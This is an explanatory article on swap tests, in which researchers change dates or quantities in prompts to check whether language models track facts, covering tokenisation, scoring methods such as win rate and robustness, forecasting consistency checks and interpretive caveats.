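# Changing dates and quantities in sentences to test factual consistency in language models

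## What does changing a date or a number in a sentence test?

In a swap test, a researcher changes only a date or a quantity in a text and compares a language model's behaviour before and after, to find out whether the output depends on the particular facts in the text or only on its general subject. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, give the example "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama". This answer is right because Obama held the office from 20 January 2009 to 20 January 2017. Their other version changes the year to 1998, which makes the answer wrong because Bill Clinton was president then.

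A model that tracks the fact should give "Barack Obama" a clearly higher probability after the 2011 question than after the 1998 one. A model that has only learned which names go with which topics would make Obama a likely answer to both, with little effect from the year, because "President", "USA" and "Barack Obama" occur together in an enormous amount of text. Both models would make Obama a likely answer to the 2011 question, so we need to change the year to distinguish them.

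### Probabilities and tokens

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one piece, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Answering a question works the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is added, it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

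The probability of a longer text is a product, in which each piece has its probability given everything before it:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) adds one more factor, the probability that the text ends at that point. For the Obama pair only the part of the product that covers the answer matters. Suppose (the figures are invented) that after the 2011 question a model gives "Barack" 0.5 and then "Obama" 0.98. The answer as a whole gets 0.49. If "Barack" drops to 0.04 after the 1998 question, the answer gets about 0.04, and the model has told the two years apart. The condition is

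Pr(Barack Obama | question, 2011) > Pr(Barack Obama | question, 1998)

This condition is fairly weak. A model with 0.9 on the left and 0.7 on the right meets it but would still usually answer "Barack Obama" for 1998.

A researcher can also ask the model directly whether the sentence is true, but this measures something different from comparing probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on knowledge of language and found that direct questions generally gave worse results than the models' probabilities, so a model can answer a question wrongly and still have the knowledge. The study did not test dates, but there is no obvious reason why the results would be different for them.

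Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Most developers build this list using byte pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes. The method starts with single characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the joined pair to the list, and repeats this until the list is full. It splits numbers inconsistently. In GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, a number like 710 could be a single token while 711 was split into parts.

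Later developers instead set fixed rules for splitting numbers into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits in threes from the left, so 2011 becomes 201|1 and 1998 becomes 199|8. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that the Qwen models and the early Llama models split every number into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for each number of up to three digits. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that groups digits in threes from the right, so 1234567 becomes 1|234|567 and a given position in a token always has the same place value.

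The way digits are grouped into tokens had large effects on older models. Singh and Strouse gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 additions with numbers of seven to nine digits. GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right when the numbers were plain digits and 97.8% when they had commas, which make the grouping start from the right. GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well as commas, so familiarity with commas does not explain the gain.

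Full dates fare worse than plain numbers. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) show that a tokenizer can split 20250312 into 202|503|12, so that neither the year nor the month has its own token. Heavy splitting was correlated with accuracy up to ten points lower on uncommon dates, such as historical and future ones, but these dates are also rarer in training text, which may explain some of the drop. They also found that larger models put the fragments back together at an earlier stage of processing. The effect varies by language. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation between splitting and accuracy at date arithmetic of −0.97 in Hausa but only −0.17 in English.

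Tokens are probably a minor concern for an English swap test on a strong current model. But two edits that look equally small to a reader can still differ in size for the model. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that tokens have no built-in numerical value, so a model has to learn from usage alone how 153 differs from 154.

### Minimal pairs

In linguistics, a minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, like "pat" and "bat". In tests of language models, the term refers to two texts that are identical except for one element, in this case a date or a number.

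We can learn very little from the probability of a single sentence, so these tests compare pairs. As Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) note in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, a language model gives every string a probability above zero. That probability depends on the string's length, how common its words are, and how likely anyone is to express that message at all. GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth write about one moon. Most of these influences cancel when two strings carry the same message and differ in one error.

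If a pair is badly matched, differences other than the error can affect the result. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". The second sentence is ungrammatical, but a model may still give it a higher probability because "He" is much more common than "Cordelia", and that result wouldn't show whether the model has learned the grammar.

Their argument is about grammar and only partly applies to facts. Both sentences in a grammatical pair express the same message, whereas swapping 2011 for 1998 changes the message on purpose, and one of those years may be more common in the training text. This is a good reason to compare the probability of the answer given each year, instead of the probability of the two whole sentences. That comparison removes the effects of how common "In 2011" is as an opening and of how long and rare the name is.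 A model could still favor Obama because texts about 2011 often mention him, without having any notion of a term of office.

### Three things called consistency

The word "consistency" has at least three meanings in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

It can mean agreement with the world. The Obama pair is about this: history decides which version is true.

Factual consistency can also mean agreement with a source text. If a company report gives growth of 21% and a summary gives 12%, the summary is inconsistent with the report, even if 12% is the true figure. Checkers for this kind of error, such as FactCC, have used number swaps as training data.

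Consistency can also mean agreement among a model's own answers, whether or not they are true. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) with ParaRel, a set of 328 phrasings of 38 relations. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should lead to the same television network, even if it is the wrong one. BERT-large, a model from 2018, gave matching answers for 61.1% of the pairs of phrasings. It was correct 48.1% of the time on the standard phrasing, but correct under every phrasing only 29.5% of the time. A dummy model that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

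### Changes that flip the label and changes that keep it

The "label" of a test item is its correct answer, such as true or false. A label-flipping change alters that answer, for example by making a true statement false, while a label-preserving change alters the form of the item but not its answer.

Akhtar, Shankarampeta and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, used tables of facts to make both label-preserving and label-flipping examples. One table gives the release date of the film *Hulk* as 20 June 2003. Writing this as 20-06-2003 preserves the label, and replacing it with 12-08-2009 flips it. Likewise, changing "two hours" to "2 hours" preserves the label, but changing it to "1 hours" flips it.

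A new value does not always flip the label, though. The tennis player Rafael Nadal turned professional in 2001, so it is true that he did so after 2000 and also after 1995. Similarly, replacing 2011 with 2012 in the question about Obama would leave the answer correct. Somebody has to check each change against the facts, and even that may not settle the label when the numbers are approximate. For *Hulk*, which runs for 138 minutes, Akhtar and colleagues count "about two hours" as true and "about 150 minutes" as false, although 150 is closer to 138 than 120 is. A model's answer could therefore be defensible even if it differs from their labels.

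### Why dates and quantities

Changing the year in a sentence leaves its grammar and topic the same. Replacing "the USA" with "France" would change the topic, and a model could reject the name Obama just because it rarely appears with France. The wrong value is also the same type as the right one, so the form of the sentence doesn't reveal the error. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example: a note recording a blood pressure of 120/80 and one recording 180/110 can have nearly identical wording but describe very different levels of risk.

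Values also have an order, so errors differ in size. The end of 2008 is less than three weeks from the start of Obama's term, while the end of 1998 is ten years from it. A model that gets 2008 wrong may have learned the start date slightly imprecisely, but one that gets 1798 wrong is unlikely to have learned anything about the term.

One date or quantity can also imply others. If a statement was true throughout 1998, it was true in May 1998 and on every day of that month, and the same holds for a statement that was false throughout the year. The reverse doesn't hold, because something true in May 1998 may have stopped being true by June. Similarly, a stake of over 15% in a company is also a stake of over 10%. Researchers can use these implications to check whether a model's responses are consistent with each other without collecting new facts.

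Finally, dates are easy to change automatically. Most edits that alter the right answer need a person who understands the text, because a program that could make them reliably would usually have to be able to do the task already. But if a database has the start and end of a president's term, a few lines of code can label every year before, during and after it. Ammar Khodja and colleagues turned 2,003 facts into more than 521,000 statements this way.

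### Earlier tests

In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recover a number's value from its word vector, the list of numbers that stands for a word inside a model. This worked well for values up to 1,000 with two widely used sets of vectors, GloVe and word2vec. BERT, which breaks numbers into fragments, did worse. A network using BERT's vectors correctly picked the largest of five numbers from a range up to 9,999 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

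They also altered the numbers in DROP, a reading test with many passages about American football. Multiplying every number in a passage by the same factor doesn't change which field goal is longest. But when the factor was between 11 and 100, the score of the best model of the time on questions about the longest or shortest fell from 67.7 to 32.0 out of 100. Adding a number of up to 20 to each value lowered its score by only 3.6 points. The model could compare numbers about as large as those in its training data, but not much larger ones.

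A year later Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a more general method. A contrast set is a small group of edited versions of one test item, written by experts, with slight changes that typically change the right answer. They made such sets for ten datasets. In one edit for DROP, they changed the dates of two events in a passage about a war to reverse their order. The model they tested on DROP scored 79.9 on the original questions, 54.2 on the edited ones overall, and 47.3 on those that reordered events. It got every version right in only 39% of the sets. Gardner and colleagues also tested people on four of the datasets, not including DROP, and found that they did nearly as well on the edited items as on the originals. They note that a contrast set can show that a model fails but cannot confirm that it would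 get every similar case right.

Swap tests and paraphrase tests are useful together because they catch different failures. ParaRel rewords a prompt without changing the correct answer, whereas contrast sets, like date and number swaps, make small edits that usually change it. A model that ignored years could answer every paraphrase of the Obama question correctly but would fail the swap. A model whose output changed sharply after any small edit would pass many swaps by accident but fail the paraphrases. A fall in the probability of "Barack Obama" when 2011 becomes 1998 is therefore stronger evidence that the model is using the year if the probability barely changes when "In 2011" becomes "In the year 2011".

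## How is such a test built and scored?

To build a swap test, a researcher chooses a fact or text with a value they can check, replaces that value with others, and works out the right answer after each change. The last step is easy to get wrong, and a model's score means little if these answers are wrong.

### Choosing facts and new values

Ammar Khodja and colleagues built the TimeStress dataset from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They stored each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (such as Barack Obama, president and USA), with start and end dates.

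They then removed facts that were true in two separate periods, so that every date outside a fact's period would be wrong. Grover Cleveland, for example, was president of the USA from 1885 to 1889 and again from 1893 to 1897, so a program that had only the first term would mislabel 1895 as wrong. They also required a start date, an end date before 2021, and a duration of more than three years, which leaves at least two full calendar years inside the period. They kept only popular facts, judged by visits to the Wikipedia articles on the subject and object, because the test can't measure how precisely a model dates a fact that wasn't in its training data.

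OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the facts into questions in the past tense. The researchers read a random sample of 50 questions and found one faulty. An example in their instructions to GPT-4o wrongly gives Kolkata as the capital of British India in 1929, although Delhi had replaced it in 1911. The error didn't affect the labels because those instructions were for wording the questions.

To draw the dates, they took the midpoint m of the period and its duration d, and sampled years from m − 5d to m + 5d in steps of d/20, leaving out years after 2020. The relative position of a year is

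α = (midpoint of the year − m) / d

For Obama, d is 8 years and m is January 2013. This puts 2011 at about −0.19, 2008 at −0.57 and 1998 at −1.82. Years fully inside the period lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Obama held office for only part of 2009 and of 2017, so these years are "transitional" and are excluded from the comparisons. Each year is also given a random month, and a random day in that month, so that a fact has equally many dates at each level of precision.

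Dividing by the duration puts short and long facts on one scale, but the number of years that counts as "near" then depends on how long the fact held. Beirut belonged to the Ottoman Empire from 1520 to 1918, so a date with an α of 0.75 is a century too late.

A date far from the correct one can also leave the question with no right answer. One TimeStress item asks who Pierce Brosnan's wife was in 1954, when he was a baby. In the Obama example, by contrast, the wrong year does have a right answer, Bill Clinton. A correct year should still score higher than 1954, but if it doesn't, the reason may be that there is no other name for the model to predict.

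Other researchers start from a text instead of a database. In *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) made training examples for a program that checks claims against a source. They looked for claims containing times, dates and quantities, and had a language model, Mistral-7B, write two kinds of replacement for each value: the same value in another form ("100" to "one hundred") and a different value ("100" to "101"). A program then put the replacement into the claim. For similar edits to names, this method worked better than asking the model to rewrite the whole claim. It also leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, which a minimal pair requires.

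A replacement quantity should ideally keep the original's number of digits, unit and roundness. If the height of a hill changes from "2,000 ft" to "20,713 ft", a model could reject the claim without checking the source, because no hill is that high. If both the number and the unit change, the new claim may still be true, since 2,000 ft is about 610 m.

Values close to the original make the test harder, but their labels are less certain. One source that Wang and colleagues quote describes the Blue Ridge Mountains as reaching "about 2,000 ft". A claim of 2,001 ft would be a bad test item because it is not clearly false. A claim of 2,700 ft would be safer.

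After changing the numbers in a word problem, researchers have to compute the new answer, usually with a short program that stores the solution as a formula. They also have to discard versions that make no sense, such as one in which a bus seats 3.5 children.

### Comparing probabilities

Once the dates have labels, the researcher can compare probabilities as in the Obama example. Models split text into tokens differently, and the end of the question can fall in the middle of a token. Ammar Khodja and colleagues therefore split the question and answer into tokens as one text, find the shortest run of tokens at the end that contains the whole answer, and multiply the probabilities of those tokens.

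Write q for the question, o for the answer, y⁺ for a correct year and y⁻ for an incorrect one. The model wins a comparison if

Pr(o | q, y⁺) > Pr(o | q, y⁻)

and the two scores for a fact are

win rate = comparisons won / comparisons made

robustness = 1 if the win rate is 1, otherwise 0

The scores for a model are the averages of these over all facts.

Suppose we test Obama's presidency with three correct and four incorrect years, and a model gives "Barack Obama" these (invented) probabilities:

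| Year | Label | Probability of "Barack Obama" |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | correct | 0.62 |
| 2011 | correct | 0.55 |
| 2014 | correct | 0.48 |
| 2019 | incorrect | 0.50 |
| 2006 | incorrect | 0.30 |
| 2003 | incorrect | 0.12 |
| 1998 | incorrect | 0.05 |

There are 3 × 4 = 12 comparisons. The model wins all of them except 2014 against 2019, so its win rate is 11/12, or about 92%, and its robustness is 0.

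A model that ordered the years at random would win half of its comparisons on average. To be robust, it would have to put the three correct years in the top three places. There are 35 ways to choose three places out of seven, so the chance of this is 1 in 35. TimeStress has on average 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates per fact at each level of precision. That gives 814 comparisons, and the chance that a random ordering gets them all right is about one in 20 trillion.

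A model is therefore very unlikely to be robust on a fact by luck, but the test is also very strict, and it gets stricter with every date a researcher adds. If a model won each comparison with probability 0.99, and the comparisons were independent, it would win all 12 in our example 89% of the time, but all 814 only 0.03% of the time. (They aren't really independent, because each year appears in many of them.) This strictness affects how to read the main result of TimeStress, that the best of 18 models was robust on only 6% of facts. Robustness scores, unlike win rates, are comparable between datasets only if the facts have similar numbers of dates.

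### Why the year comes first

The reverse test, which gives the model the fact and checks which year it assigns the highest probability, is less reliable because it favors years that appear much more often in text than others.

By Bayes' rule,

Pr(y | q, o) = Pr(y | q) × Pr(o | q, y) / Pr(o | q)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the year before we know the answer. For example, Andrew Johnson was president from April 1865 to March 1869, so 1866 is a correct year and 2016 is a wrong one. Suppose a model gives 2016 a probability of 0.04 in questions about presidents and 1866 only 0.001, and gives "Andrew Johnson" a probability of 0.5 after 1866 and 0.02 after 2016. The answer is 25 times as likely after the correct year. But in the reversed test we multiply 0.001 by 0.5 and 0.04 by 0.02, which gives 0.0005 for 1866 and 0.0008 for 2016, so the wrong year scores higher.

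When we score the answer given the year, the probability of the year itself drops out. What remains is closely related to pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(o; y | q) = log [ Pr(o | q, y) / Pr(o | q) ]

The denominator is the probability of the answer when the year is unknown, so it doesn't depend on y. For a fixed question and answer, ranking the years by Pr(o | q, y) gives the same order as ranking them by PMI, without computing the denominator. Raw probabilities can't be compared this way across different answers, because the denominator for "Andrew Johnson" is different from the one for "Barack Obama".

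PMI measures association, though, and a year can be strongly associated with a name without being a correct answer. Obama won the presidential election in 2008, so a model may well associate him more with that year than with some years of his second term.

### Scoring verdicts and answers

Many swap tests score only what the model writes. If the task is to judge whether a statement is true, or whether a source supports it, the simplest score is the share of correct verdicts. Researchers should calculate it separately for label-flipping and label-preserving changes, because a model that rejects every statement gets 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second.

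Wang and colleagues found an error that only a label-preserving change could reveal. AlignScore, an automatic checker from 2023, scores how well a source supports a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave 0.98 to a claim that the typical elevations of the Blue Ridge Mountains are "2,000 ft", but 0.02 to the same claim without the comma. A checker this sensitive to formatting could still do very well on a test that used only label-flipping changes.

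Classifying claims as consistent or inconsistent from a score like this requires a cut-off. Wang and colleagues avoid choosing one by reporting the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen consistent claim scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. This is calculated in the same way as the win rate, except that it pools claims about different texts.

The flip rate requires no correct answers at all:

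flip rate = items on which the answer changes / all items

The flip rate, which is how often the model's answer changes, should be high after label-flipping changes and low after label-preserving ones. It is a crude score by itself because a change from one wrong answer to another counts as a flip. Models with some randomness in their output also sometimes flip when nothing has changed, and rewording can cause flips too, so a flip rate needs a paraphrase baseline.

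Sometimes a changed answer is an error only if it changes in one direction. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records from the USA. For each suspect they made ten altered records by changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the arrest charge between a misdemeanour and a felony. The model may reasonably deny bail once the record is worse, but it is an error to deny bail on the original record and grant it on a worse one. Lawyers could agree on that even if they disagreed about whether the suspect should get bail. The model made this error in 78 of the 1,560 cases (5%).

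For word problems, another useful score is the share of edited problems that still receive the old answer:

old-answer share = edited problems that get the original answer / edited problems whose correct answer is new

The second part of the definition matters because some edits don't change the answer. For example, changing three boxes of 4 pens to two boxes of 6 still gives 12 pens.

Suppose a model solves 150 problems, and we then change the numbers so that every answer is different. It gets 120 of the new versions right, gives the old answer to 18, and gives some other wrong answer to 12. Its accuracy is 80%, its flip rate (the share of answers that changed) is 88%, and its old-answer share is 12%. The 12 other errors are probably slips in calculation, which harder numbers would also cause. The 18 old answers suggest that the model recalled the original problem or failed to use the new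 number. Some may be coincidences, especially if the answers are small whole numbers.

### Tests that need no answer key

Any event that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035, so the probability for 2035 cannot be lower than the probability for 2030. If a model gives 60% for 2030 and 50% for 2035, at least one of its answers is wrong, and we can tell this before either date arrives.

Fluri and colleagues generalize this idea. If questions are related in a known way, their true answers must also be related in a known way, and a model's answers should follow the same relation. Software engineers have long used such rules to find bugs in programs whose correct output is unknown, a method called metamorphic testing. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

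To test consistency across dates, Fluri and colleagues wrote 50 questions about quantities that can only rise or only fall over time, and asked each question for the years 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The questions covered sports records, such as the men's 100 metres, how many people will have done something, such as climbing Mount Everest, and how often something will have happened, such as the approval of a new medicine in the USA. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which reasoned in writing before giving a number. They asked every question several times and took the median answer.

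They scored each set of five forecasts with Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 if the forecasts are in the required order and −1 if they are in the reverse order:

violation = (1 − ρ) / 2

This runs from 0 to 1, and they called anything above 0.2 a strong violation. Swapping two neighbouring forecasts gives only 0.05, so a strong violation means that the order is badly wrong. These were the results, where temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is:

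| Model | Temperature | Strong violations | Mean violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 42% | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 26% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 16% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 12% | 0.11 |

With 50 questions, the difference between 16% and 12% is two questions. The gap between the two models at temperature 0 is much larger, 21 questions against 8.

The score depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a predicted 100-metre record that gets slower by a hundredth of a second counts as much as one that gets slower by two seconds. It also penalises ties, although a record can stand for years. A model that predicts the same time for the first four years and a faster one for 2040 is consistent, but its violation is about 0.15. Ties like this raise the mean but can't produce a strong violation unless all five forecasts are equal, in which case ρ is undefined.

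The prompt may explain some of the failures. It included a worked example that estimated how many people will have climbed all 14 of the world's highest peaks by 2030. The example added 2.5 climbers a year for 9 years to the 44 so far, which makes about 67. If a model applies the same method to 2032 but with a rate of 2 a year, it gets 44 + 2 × 11 = 66. Each estimate is reasonable on its own, but they can't both be right because the total can't fall between 2030 and 2032.

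### How large is a violation?

Two of the same researchers worked on a successor to this study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). In it, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues criticise the earlier scores as ad hoc and hard to compare across checks, and replace them with the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. Their rule for ordered questions is that if P implies Q, the forecast for P must not be higher than the forecast for Q. For example, the model must not give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2035.

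In their version the model acts as a market maker whose prices move as the trader bets. If p is the probability for the earlier deadline and r the probability for the later one, and p is greater than r, the guaranteed profit works out as

V = −2 log [ √(p r) + √((1 − p)(1 − r)) ]

For 60% and 50% this is 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues start to count a violation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the rule by at least this much in 27% of pairs built from prediction-market questions and 18% of pairs built from news articles. The pairs covered implications in general, not only deadlines.

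*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) also uses guaranteed profit, but with fixed prices and a limit on the total stake. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. If a model gives the earlier of two deadlines a higher probability (p) than the later one (r), the measure is (p − r)/2. A trader gains at least this much by betting half a dollar on the later deadline and half a dollar against the earlier one.

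The two measures can disagree about which error is worse. With fixed prices, a fall from 60% to 50% is worse than a fall from 5% to 1%, at 0.05 against 0.02. With moving prices, the fall from 5% to 1% is worse, at about 0.016 against 0.010. If small probabilities matter, as they do for rare disasters, the moving-price ranking seems better, because 5% and 1% are very different risks.

### Recent results

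The newest of these tests changes quantities and keeps the deadline fixed. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave each of ten forecasting questions six thresholds. For example, they asked for the probability that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, then below $140, and so on down to $100. A price below $140 is also below $150, so the probabilities should never rise as the threshold falls. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, gave 80% for $150 and 90% for $140.

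They ran this check and two others, which used negated and reworded questions, on three models. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the items failed for almost every combination of model and check. When they asked the related questions in one chat, the failure rate across all three checks fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one item in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model from 2026.

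The failure rate for separate chats is high partly because the rule is strict. Six thresholds make 15 pairs, and a reversal of any size in any pair counts as a failure. The models also answered with some randomness, and unlike the study by Fluri and colleagues, this test didn't average repeated answers, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable. Still, under the same rule, the failure rate was much higher in separate chats than in a single chat. A model that can see its earlier answers can keep the next one consistent with them, but it is less clear that it has a stable estimate to begin with.

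This may also explain the more favourable result in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which reports excellent consistency for most models. It scores them on chains of outcomes in which one implies the next. The linked outcomes belong to the same event, so the models probably rated them together.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, using 14 overlapping ranges and a separate session for each question. The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could make the incoherence ten times as large.

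### What a pass means

A model can pass all of these tests and still forecast badly. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but perfectly coherent. Still, the more coherent of their 15 models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found a weaker link for the ordering rule alone, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.21 between violations and forecasting error on their two sets of questions.

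Ordering tests also miss models that ignore the deadline, which is an important failure when testing dates. A model that gives 30% for both 2030 and 2035 passes, because the test only requires that the probability not fall as the deadline gets later. The equal estimates may be justified if the event is very unlikely to happen in those five years, or the model may have ignored the deadline. Paleka and colleagues connect such checks to scope insensitivity, people's tendency to give similar estimates however large or small the thing they are asked about. Logic alone doesn't determine how much the probability should rise between two deadlines, so researchers need outcomes, or at least a good estimate of how often such events happen, to catch this failure.

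## When does the result show that a model tracks facts?

A model that ignores the deadline can pass an ordering test, and a model that has no idea when Obama was in office might still pass a swap test. Suppose a model gives "Barack Obama" a much higher probability after the 2011 question than after the 1998 one. The usual conclusion is that it tracks when he was president. This relies on three premises:

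1. A model that tracks the fact responds when the value changes.
2. A model that only follows surface patterns in text does not respond.
3. Nothing else about the edit would produce the same response.

Each of these has exceptions, so a pass is evidence for the conclusion but doesn't prove it. By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds that the model tracks the fact by

Pr(result | model tracks the fact) / Pr(result | model follows surface patterns)

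As an invented example, suppose that a model that tracks the fact wins 95% of comparisons between a correct and an incorrect year, and that a model with only loose associations wins 75%. Each win then multiplies the odds that the tested model tracks the fact by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27. Each loss multiplies those odds by 0.05/0.25, or 0.2, which cancels almost seven wins. Evidence from wins therefore builds slowly unless the researcher picks comparisons that a model with only loose associations would probably lose.

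The first premise is the most likely of the three to be true, but a model can have learned a fact and still not respond to a value that contradicts it. It may treat the odd value as an accidental error. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), models that had to interpret sentences while doing arithmetic often took an implausible sentence to mean something plausible. A model that did this with a wrong date would answer as if the date were right.

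### Facts and surface patterns as predictions

"Surface pattern" is too vague to test until we turn it into a prediction. Imagine one model that uses Obama's term of office and another that uses only how often his name appears near each year. The first should give him a high probability for every date from 20 January 2009 to 20 January 2017 and a low one for every other date, with a sharp step at each end. For the second,

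Pr(o | q, y) rises with n(o, y) / n(y)

where n(y) is the number of passages in the training text that mention the year y, and n(o, y) is the number that mention both the year and Obama. This ratio probably starts to rise before he takes office and falls gradually after he leaves.

| Comparison | Model uses the term of office | Model uses co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 and 1998 | 2011 higher | 2011 higher |
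| 2014 and 2008 | 2014 higher | either, as he won an election in 2008 |
| 1 February and 1 January 2009 | February higher | little difference |
| 2011 and 2014 | about equal | the year with more coverage higher |

The standard Obama pair is the first row, where both models give the same result. The other three rows are more informative.

Real models show signs of both. The verb tense that OLMo 2 models predict after a year partly follows counts from their training text, according to *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). In TimeStress, the 18 models gave the answer a clearly higher probability with a year in which the fact began or ended than with an incorrect year. Ammar Khodja and colleagues suggest that this is because training text mentions a fact most often together with those years. They didn't count mentions to check, and a model that used the fact's validity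 period should also prefer those years to incorrect ones, because they are partly correct.

The year in a prompt does more than favour names that are typical of that year, so the simplest co-occurrence account is incomplete. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) changed only the year in prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They measured how much of the year's effect on the model's internal representation of the subject (here, Ronaldo) was the same for all subjects. In four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this shared part accounted for at most about a quarter of the effect. The rest could still be a learned association between Ronaldo, 2010 and Real Madrid in particular.

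If a model had enough separate associations to give the right answer for every day of every president's term, it would be hard to say how it differed from a model that tracks facts. A more useful question is which of these predictions hold, and over what range of dates.

### Harder tests of association

A pass is more convincing when the question combines facts that probably don't appear together in the training text. The basketball player Jimmy Butler joined the Chicago Bulls in 2011, and few texts are likely to mention who was president at the time. A model that answers "Barack Obama" has done more than repeat a familiar pairing, but it could still have combined two associations, one between Butler and 2011 and another between 2011 and Obama. Outsiders also can't search most models' training text to check that a combination is new. Researchers can put invented people and dates in the prompt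 instead, but that tests reading and provides little evidence about stored knowledge.

Another way is to reverse the question, which models often fail to answer. After training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'", a model may be unable to name the film's director. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods on invented facts like this one. Standard training gave almost no correct reversed answers. Methods that hide words and train the model to restore them reached 86.4% with BERT-Large and 45.0% with Gemma 3 4B. Both scores fell to 0% if training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for.

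In the models that succeeded, the internal representation of a reversed fact was still far from that of the original. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately, so a model can pass in both directions without storing them as one fact. A failure isn't conclusive either. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces such failures to the order of words in training, and finds that the models it tested understood inverse relations.

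Third, knowledge should transfer from years to months and exact days. Ammar Khodja and colleagues took facts on which a model was perfect at one level of precision and checked whether it was also perfect at another. The five most robust models failed this test in 38% of cases on average. Adding an explanation of how years, months and days relate raised the success rate only from 62% to 68%.

A perfect score requires winning hundreds of comparisons, so a slight disturbance from the extra words could be enough to prevent one. A model can also pass by ignoring "12 March" in "12 March 2014" and using only the year, because TimeStress leaves out exact days in years when the fact began or ended. Including those days would make the test better. For example, George W. Bush was president on 1 January 2009 and Obama on 1 February 2009, so a model couldn't answer from the year alone.

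### Would any edit have changed the answer?

A model's answer may change after a swap simply because the text changed. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection about prompt edits in general. A researcher can change a patient's gender in a prompt only by changing the words that express it. There are many ways to do this, and each also changes other things, such as how common the words are and how they fit the sentence. Every edit therefore combines the intended change with a change of wording, which is known in causal inference as a compound treatment. The same is true of dates, since "In 2011", "during 2011" and "three years after 2008" all express the same year.

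One study compared the effect of swapping gendered words with the effect of a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. It used 919 diagnosis questions from the MedQA medical exam set whose answers should not depend on the patient's gender. Swapping all the gendered words changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and rewording one sentence instead changed 14.1%. The gap is about seven questions, well within chance (p = 0.27). For a 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 7.4% for the swap and 6.0% for the rewording, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Gender seems to have had some effect on the larger model, but most of its changed answers came from general sensitivity to wording.

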